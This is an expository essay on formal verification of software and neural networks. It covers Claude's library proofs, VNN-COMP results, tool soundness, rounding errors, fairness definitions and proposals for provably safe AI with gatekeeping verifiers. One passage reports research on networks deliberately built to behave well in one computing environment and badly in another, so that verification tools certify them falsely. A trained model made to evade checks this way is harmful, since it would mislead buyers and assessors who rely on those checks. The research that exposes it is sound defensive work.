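The maker of a CV-ranking program cannot spend twenty person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, a project by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that the labour is now less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

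The team started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, in which small programs pass random inputs to widely used libraries and a tool detects crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each claim is that a compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for *every* input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's core program checked them. The work took a few weeks.

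The proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. Nobody needs to read them, because the checker verifies them automatically. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

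These claims are much weaker than the one about seL4. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, so an XML reader that silently dropped every second entry could pass. The proofs cover only the entry points that the test programs use. They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type that few phones or servers use. They do not cover problems with libraries loaded at run time or with misbehaving hardware. For some libraries, Claude patched the code before the proof was done, so the proof does not apply to products that still contain the old version.

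Other teams have gone beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor type in most PCs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's system of that name to the Arm machine code of the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved far more than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model on which the 6.5 million lines of proof rest.

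Deciding what to prove has not become easier as quickly as proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but another of Anthropic's experiments supports the same conclusion. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. Only testing could show whether that description matched Python as people use it, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known borderline cases.

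As proofs take less work to produce, more products will also be called "formally verified." Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but observes that people mean "lots of different things" by the phrase. For a library, the phrase might mean that no input crashes the code or that every answer is right, and a buyer would have to ask which.

### The parts of an AI product within reach

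In the CV-ranking program, the code that reads uploaded files is probably the best candidate for proof. It takes input from strangers, and "no file can crash it or overwrite its memory" is the kind of exact claim that Claude proved. Access checks are another candidate, because a rule such as "no recruiter can open another company's applications" is clearly defined in terms of accounts and files. A proven check can also block model output that breaks an exact rule.

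Proofs are also starting to reach the underlying layers of software. Much AI software runs on CPython, the standard program for executing Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate its functions into Lean, test each translation against the original and prove theorems about it. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython and collected 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions SF-Tensor, a start-up that is formalising a low-level Nvidia language. The start-up aims to prove the correctness of GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on graphics chips.

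If SF-Tensor succeeds, a proof about such a program could show that the chip multiplies the weights by the input correctly. The proof would hold for any weights, whether they come from a good ranking model, come from a model that prefers applicants called Thomas, or are random numbers. The weights are data to the code that runs a network, just like the CV. A proof about the ranking itself has to include the weights as part of the program.

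## How is a property of a neural network proven, and for which networks?

Most of the difficulty in proving something about a neural network comes from the simple function at the end of each unit. The most common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU splits the calculation into two cases, depending on whether its input is negative, and a network can have many thousands of ReLUs.

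### A proof by hand

This network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

In the notation introduced earlier, the claim is:

{0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1} y = f(x₁, x₂) {y ≤ 1.5}

The simplest method computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property.

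The claim is still true. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. We missed this contradiction because we considered each unit's range separately.

Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y never exceeds 1, which is below the claimed limit.

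Linear bounds can also keep the connection between h₁ and h₂ without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1. This method is called linear bound propagation, and the strongest tools rely on it.

Lines can also be too coarse. Suppose the first unit computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead. The largest possible y is still 1, but the lines now give only y ≤ x₂ + ½, which can be as high as 1.5. To prove y ≤ 1.2 with these lines, a tool has to split on both units, since each can be on or off regardless of the other. That makes four cases, and y is at most 1 in all of them.

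### From four cases to 2ⁿ

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input is positive for some of the network inputs that the claim covers and negative for others. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 units each, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases per network, a 91-digit number.

Tools avoid checking most of these cases individually by using branch-and-bound. A tool first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the problem on one undecided unit, or halves the range of one input, and computes new bounds for each part. It doesn't split a part further once the bounds prove the claim there, which can settle an enormous number of cases at once. Most tools also search for a counterexample.

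No known method is fast on every network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that the verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems that are equally hard in the worst case. Test problems described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrate why. Their designer turns logical formulas into ReLU networks so that an allowed input can raise the output to 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would therefore also solve all such logic problems quickly, which nobody has found a way to do.

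Verification is usually faster than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tried their solver, Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, scores five possible advisories, and chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is roughly that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, the field's latest annual competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, taking at most 116 seconds on each and about two seconds on many.

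They proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47. The designer of a real system would have to retrain the networks in those cases or put a conventional safety net around them.

### Complete, incomplete and probabilistic methods

Given enough time, a complete tool settles every question of the kind it accepts. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks because the number of cases is finite. An incomplete tool may return "unknown". Carrying ranges through the toy network is incomplete, since more time would not lower the bound from 2 to 1.5. An incomplete tool can still be sound, in which case its proofs are just as valid.

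One of the competition's organisers entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, to see how well a tool could do without splitting. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds. In the main part of the competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics chip. Still, simple methods seem much better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

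A cheaper kind of incomplete check avoids following the input through the layers case by case. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains how it works for a network that sorts inputs into classes. Let m be the lead of the winning class over another class for a given input. Suppose that moving the input by a distance ε can change this lead by at most L times ε. Then the other class cannot overtake as long as

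m > L · ε.

With a lead of 0.5 and L = 2, no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and a tool can calculate an upper limit for it from the weights. The check then takes milliseconds per input. But a single L has to cover the steepest part of the whole network, so the check rejects many safe inputs.

Engineers can reduce this problem by designing the network so that L stays small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters (weights and added constants), so size alone does not rule out a proof. The guarantees are narrow, however. One of the distances used is ε = 1. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and a picture has 150,528 of them, a change of that size could turn one value from fully dark to fully bright or, if spread evenly, shift every value by about two-thirds of one of the 255 brightness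 steps in an ordinary image file.

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for working with almost any network. The product adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the majority answer. If the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and σ is the strength of the noise, then the majority answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

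σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the distance is about 0.58. The theorem is exact, but nobody can know p exactly. The maker estimates it from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It also applies to the majority vote and not to the network on its own, so the product has to run the network many times for every answer.

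*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a verification toolbox, which includes another probabilistic method. For networks too large for exact analysis, the toolbox samples inputs and calculates a range that will contain the output for another random input with a stated probability. This works for any kind of network and is useful for segmenting medical images. But it is not formal verification, because some inputs may still violate the specification, and an attacker would look for them.

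### Which properties people prove

Local robustness is by far the most common property to prove. The precondition allows any change up to a set size to one given input, and the postcondition requires the network's answer to stay the same. Each proof covers one input, so a maker with 10,000 test pictures needs 10,000 proofs, and a customer's new picture needs another. A proof doesn't show that the answer is right or that local robustness is what users need.

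Researchers measure the robustness of a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and for which they can also prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks that one of the organisers had trained to make proofs easier. The test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

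| Network | Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 brightness steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 brightness steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8 brightness steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 brightness steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The proofs cover only about two-thirds of the pictures, even for a change of two brightness steps, which most people would not notice. Training networks to withstand larger changes greatly reduces their accuracy on unaltered pictures. The wider network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. It may be no less robust, because the tool ran out of time on more than twice as many of its pictures. An assessor who compares products by certified accuracy would partly be comparing how easy the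 networks are to analyse.

Output limits, such as the ACAS Xu properties, are closer to what engineers usually mean by a requirement. Other competition problems check whether a network that plans power grid operation keeps voltages and line loads within tolerance, or whether a network for aircraft maintenance estimates a part's remaining life within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges. The precondition can include a large region of inputs instead of only those near one example, so the result covers more of the product's behavior.

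Monotonicity means that increasing an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. For the CV-ranking program, it could mean that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers the score. A proof has to compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language could not express directly until 2026. All 50 claims in a new set about the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be false. Some fairness claims have a similar form. NNV3 can check whether a network's prediction stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes, for all applicants in a region of inputs. For a loan or job application, such a proof supports a stronger claim than an audit of past decisions can, but it doesn't cover other details that indirectly reveal the same attribute.

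Some networks are controllers, which steer a machine. Each output changes the state of the machine, which becomes the next input, so a proof has to cover the whole loop. If a tool follows the ranges from step to step, its overestimates tend to accumulate until the ranges are useless. A better approach is to find a function V that acts like stored energy. If V falls at every step, wherever the machine is within some region, the machine must settle down. A tool can check this one step at a time, which is the same idea as in the simplified car that never reaches zero.

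At VNN-COMP 2026, two tools settled all 80 claims of this type about a small drone that moves in two dimensions, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. The drone's dynamics were modelled by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the results hold for that approximation. A separate competition deals only with such loops. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 problems in which the machine follows continuous physical equations, sometimes with sudden switches between modes.

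### Which networks are within reach

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, gives the best overall picture of what these tools can prove. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and each claim has its own time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", but loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

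The field is growing quickly. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 sets of problems and 3,618 claims. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics chip, won both years. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, came within 3% of the winning score. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

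In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%. That sounds as if the problem were almost solved, but nearly a third of these claims concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. A selection of its results gives a better idea:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Claims | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
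| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Photo classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
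| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The success rate is highest for the largest network, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Some of the claims about it allow only a single pixel to change. Almost all of the picture is then fixed, so presumably few units are undecided and the proof is short. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, but α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of the 200 claims about them. Transformers are the type of network behind today's large language models, and their internal functions are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers of the problem set used only two or three layers and replaced one of the standard components, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of the pictures correctly. The designers also removed the pictures that a simple method could handle, so the success rate on all pictures would be higher.

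Nobody proved any of the 45 claims about the three traffic-sign networks, although two of the networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs. For 36 of the claims, α,β-CROWN found a slightly changed picture that the network classifies differently. The allowed changes ranged from one to 15 brightness steps.

The difficulty of a proof depends mostly on the number of undecided units. For example, Relusplitter, a program that prepares some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but has more undecided units. The tools then need longer to prove the same claim. A maker who wants proofs therefore has a reason to choose the network's design and training with the tool in mind, as the makers of LipNeXt did.

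Another approach is to reduce the number of inputs. The image generators in the table use five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, to draw the view from a car's camera. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can then try to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for a range of distances, with only five inputs to handle instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and real cameras produce others.

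The sentence classifiers use a similar method. One is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model converts each question into 30 numbers, and the precondition is the smallest box that contains these numbers for many rewordings of the same question. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

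The developers had also adjusted their tools to the problems before these results were produced. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete tools on 79 small image networks with default settings, as an ordinary user would. Of 2,500 claims about networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of the five tools that run on ordinary processors settled 1,913, but all five settled only 42. At least one of the three tools for graphics chips settled 2,308, and all three settled 948. The tools differ in which claims they can settle, so it is worth trying several. The tools for ordinary processors could barely handle some common components. Only one of them could handle networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and it settled five of 400 claims.

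### When a tool is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verification tool reports that a property holds, it usually provides no proof that others can check, so trusting the result means trusting that the tool is sound.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main part of VNN-COMP 2026. The other five, including Vibecheck, gave none. The counts range from one, for α,β-CROWN and another tool, to 955, for Agate. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, gave 94. Not all of the wrong answers are false proofs, because they include invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

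The count may also be too low. The organisers usually don't know whether a claim is true, so they treat a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If all the tools miss the counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points. This matters for the transformers, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims and α,β-CROWN for 123, although ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. ACT's proofs may have been right, but the designers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the other tools are unlikely to expose a false proof on this problem set.

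SoundnessBench, another set of problems, addresses this by planting counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Every claim in the 2025 version was false, so any reported proof was probably the result of a bug. The 2026 version mixes in claims that seem to be true. Five tools proved the same 14 of the 60 claims. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight other answers and α,β-CROWN for one. The counterexamples were well hidden, since PyRAT, which came third overall, found only seven, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

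The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle and Rocq already do for ordinary software. Until then, an assessor can reduce the risk by asking for the same result from two tools built on different methods.

### The network that actually runs

Even a sound tool usually proves its claim for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of the additions in a network depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

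The competition runs into this problem when it checks counterexamples close to the limit. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output breaks the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

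Szász and colleagues showed that the gap can affect far more than a few borderline cases. They built networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another, then tested eight well-known verification tools on them. None of the tools was sound for the networks as they would run in practice. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision but only 0.1% at another. Such a network would not arise by accident, so the result matters most to a maker who buys a trained model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

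For honestly trained networks, the danger seems small. Murray examined three image classifiers whose certificates came from a formally verified tool that computes exactly. False certificates existed only for changes to the input of about two millionths or less. At the sizes of change normally used, a search found no test picture with a false certificate. Murray then deliberately altered the digit classifier's weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the certificates stayed the same, but at least 24 of the 9,549 were now false. For a similarly altered photo classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

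To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it can move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger lead before issuing a certificate. This loses few certificates except on the photo classifier, where extra measurements before release recover most of them. The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates does not. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues likewise expect that a sound tool will need detailed information about the computing environment, and they think a fixed order of operations would make verification much easier.

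Makers often also round the weights, because a network with 8-bit weights is smaller and faster. NNV3 can treat each weight as a range that contains both the original and the rounded value. It was tested on a digit classifier with errors the size of 8-bit rounding in one layer. It proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 pictures, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 does not yet model the 8-bit arithmetic that such a network would use.

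## Why can so little of what users care about be written as a specification?

Even a sound tool that could handle any network in a second would need the maker to supply a specification. The competition problems have exact specifications because they are about numbers, such as a range for each pixel value in one picture or an upper limit on an output. Buyers, however, want a car to notice pedestrians, a CV-ranking program to treat applicants fairly and a chatbot to do no harm. Nobody has an exact specification for any of these, and the reasons differ.

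### Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

A specification for pedestrian recognition would have to state exactly which of all possible pictures show a pedestrian. It could start with an upright shape that has a head and two legs, but it would also have to include people in wheelchairs and children in dinosaur costumes, and exclude statues, posters and reflections in shop windows. Engineers wrote rules for recognising objects by hand for decades, but trained networks worked better and replaced them.

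A specification is often much easier to write than the program. For example, "the output contains the same entries as the input, in ascending order" fully describes sorting without explaining how to sort. Pedestrian recognition has no such simple specification, because a formula that identified which pictures show a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector. If it ran fast enough, it could replace the network in the car.

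Local robustness avoids this problem because specifying it takes only a picture and a maximum size of change. But it compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is locally robust for changes of any size, and the proof takes one line. Some other properties from the previous section have the same weakness. For example, a CV-ranking program that gives everybody a score of 50 satisfies the requirements that extra experience never lowers the score and that changing only the applicant's sex never changes it.

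Certified accuracy is a better measure because it also requires the network's answer to be correct. But people label the test pictures with the correct answers, so that part of the measure is an ordinary test. If 1% of the test pictures show a pedestrian, the network that never detects one has a certified accuracy of 99%.

A network can also be too robust. A person in dark clothes on an unlit road may change the camera picture by only a few brightness steps. If the allowed change is larger than that, a network that is robust around the picture with the person must give the same answer for the picture without the person, and one of the two answers is wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with handwritten digits, which they altered enough that people read a different digit, but stayed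 within the range where the network provably kept its answer.

### A claim about the road needs a model of the road

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest starting with a specification for the whole system instead of the network. For automatic emergency braking, the maker would specify that the car keeps a minimum distance from whatever is ahead, then work out which network errors the car can tolerate. Distance has an exact meaning, so the maker doesn't have to define a pedestrian in pixels. But proving that the car keeps this distance requires a mathematical model of both cars and streets.

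The result carries over to the real street only if the model allows for everything that can happen there. A chip designer knows every wire that leads into the chip, but a car designer doesn't know how many people, vehicles or animals will turn up, let alone what they will do. Seshia and colleagues count such unknowns and human behaviour among the main difficulties.

The model can give a range instead of an exact value. Suppose it assumes only that the road allows braking at 2 m/s² or more, which is roughly what packed snow allows. A proof from this assumption covers snow, rain and dry asphalt. But to stop within 20 metres, including the distance covered during a 0.3-second delay before braking, the car may then drive no faster than 30 km/h, even on dry asphalt. If the model assumed at least 8 m/s², the limit would be 56 km/h, but the proof would no longer cover snow. The maker could add a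 sensor that detects snow, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

People's behaviour is harder to specify as a range than road conditions are. If the model includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, a car can hardly pass anyone standing at the kerb. A usable model has to assume that people mostly behave sensibly, and somebody has to decide how much carelessness the car must allow for.

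### Two exact meanings of "fair"

Even a perfect model of job applicants would not settle what "fair" means. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In group A, 50 of them are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The program shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. For group B, the maker can choose between two versions:

| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
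|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who get through | 20% | 5% | 20% |

With version 1, the same share of shortlisted people is qualified in both groups, four out of five. Statisticians call the corresponding property of scores calibration. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. Version 2 makes the error rates equal, but half of the people it shortlists from group B are unqualified.

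No cleverer program can avoid this choice merely by balancing its errors better. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people who get onto the shortlist, and q the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The share of unqualified people who get through is then

t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − q)/q.

If t and q are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the program finds no qualified people or never shortlists an unqualified one. Chouldechova (2017) derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

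In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher-risk. The program's maker used a different definition of fairness, replying that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

Both definitions are exact, unlike in the pedestrian case, so given a model of who applies, it is possible in principle to prove that a system meets either one. But with these two groups, a proof that version 1 meets its specification also proves that it violates the other. A buyer who saw only the label "proven fair" would not know this.

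Someone must also decide who counts as "qualified". If that is judged from past hiring decisions, a program can satisfy either definition while repeating the prejudices of earlier recruiters. The AI Act leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. An assessor can question that choice but can't prove it wrong by mathematics alone.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless think proofs can cover much more than they do now. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that the only sure way to control very capable AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They expect AI to do much of the proving.

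*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a three-part architecture. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that an action meets the specification according to the world model.

A large AI model might propose a schedule for an electricity grid together with a proof that no line will overload. A verifier would check the proof, and only schedules whose proofs pass would be used on the grid, so nobody would have to prove anything about the model itself.

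In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a developer who has maintained a popular testing library, raises the objection, among others, that even networks with a few billion parameters are far too large to verify usefully. The verified image classifiers described earlier, which have up to two billion parameters, have since weakened the point about size, but their guarantees cover only small changes to a picture.

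A more serious objection is that developers still have to convince everyone that the world model matches reality, and might as well spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," Hatfield-Dodds says. Supporters reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least puts them in writing, where others can examine them. This helps when the assumptions are about something measurable, like the grip of a road, but much less when nobody knows how to check them.

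The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics argue that people can simulate or measure very little of a body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a simplified bacterial cell's life. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation of the body would also need starting data that no one has. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

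Supporters answer that safety doesn't require an exact prediction. They say that showing none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell is enough to rule out human infection. The machine would refuse every sequence that fails this check, including those for some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only one route to harm, so a gene for a bacterial poison could pass.

A simpler version of the proposal uses a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. "The machine makes only sequences on this list" is an exact claim, and a proof about the machine's software seems quite feasible. But the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, which depends on the board's judgment. A buyer would also need a way to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, with no altered chip or hidden entrance.

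Critics also argued that AI might help with the proofs but would not help much with the models until it was so capable that the danger had already arrived. They were right about the proofs, and machine-written proofs about software arrived sooner than many people expected. Those successes are hardly evidence either way about how soon AI will help with models of bodies or societies.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Supporters recommend the approach for fields where the science is solid and behaviour is not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. Critics, including Hatfield-Dodds, support formal verification as one method among several.

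### What counts as harm

A safety specification for such a system would often have to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the AI Act, but describes philosophers' attempts to define the term as "a mess".

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts definitions of harm into two groups. A decision harms a person on a causal account if it causes the harm, and on a counterfactual account if the person would have been better off without it. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist a moment before a lorry would have hit her just as hard. The car harmed her on the causal account because it caused her injuries, but not on the counterfactual account, because she would have been no better off without it.

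*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines harm in a way that a tool could check. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and some other event would have led to a better one. The default is part of the model, so somebody has to choose it, and the same formula can give different results depending on the choice. Suppose a car brakes hard for a pedestrian and a passenger hurts her neck, and outcomes are judged only by her well-being. If the default is an uneventful trip, the car harmed her, because gentler braking would have spared her neck, though not the pedestrian. If the default is what passengers usually suffer in a near-collision, the car may not have harmed her.

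Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever the meaning of harm comes from outside the specification. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful and S the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the truth is before the verdict, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is above zero,

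I(O; S) < H(O).

Some uncertainty would therefore always remain. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) gives a short version of the argument. It derives the inequality from the fact that harm originates outside the system and from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

The derivation fails because the standard theorem shows only that I(O; S) is *at most* H(O), and the two can be equal. Speed limits are a counterexample. Councils set them, outside any car's software, and they vary from road to road, so H(O) is above zero. But a correct list of roads and limits removes all the uncertainty, so I(O; S) equals H(O). A strict inequality requires showing that every specification misses something about harm, which is what the derivation was meant to prove. The proof in the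 longer paper seems to assume this too.

The conclusion may still be right about harm, because people observably disagree about what is harmful. If ten doctors read the same patient file and three consider a treatment harmful while seven don't, no rule based only on the file can agree with all ten. Young proposes measuring such disagreement, for example in medical triage. Here the entropy would be 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. But it is hard to call a specification incomplete because it lacks an answer that the doctors don't agree on. The hospital would have to choose one, just as the maker of the CV-ranking program has to choose a kind of fairness.

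Proving that a system meets an incomplete specification can also be well worth doing. "The pump never delivers more than the maximum dose" covers only a small part of medical harm, but it is exact and could save lives. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly aim for claims of this kind. They specify the states a system must avoid in one setting and add a separate goal it must reach, because otherwise a car that never moves would pass. Young similarly recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does.

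### ARIA's programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme was meant to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy and clinical trials, and to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

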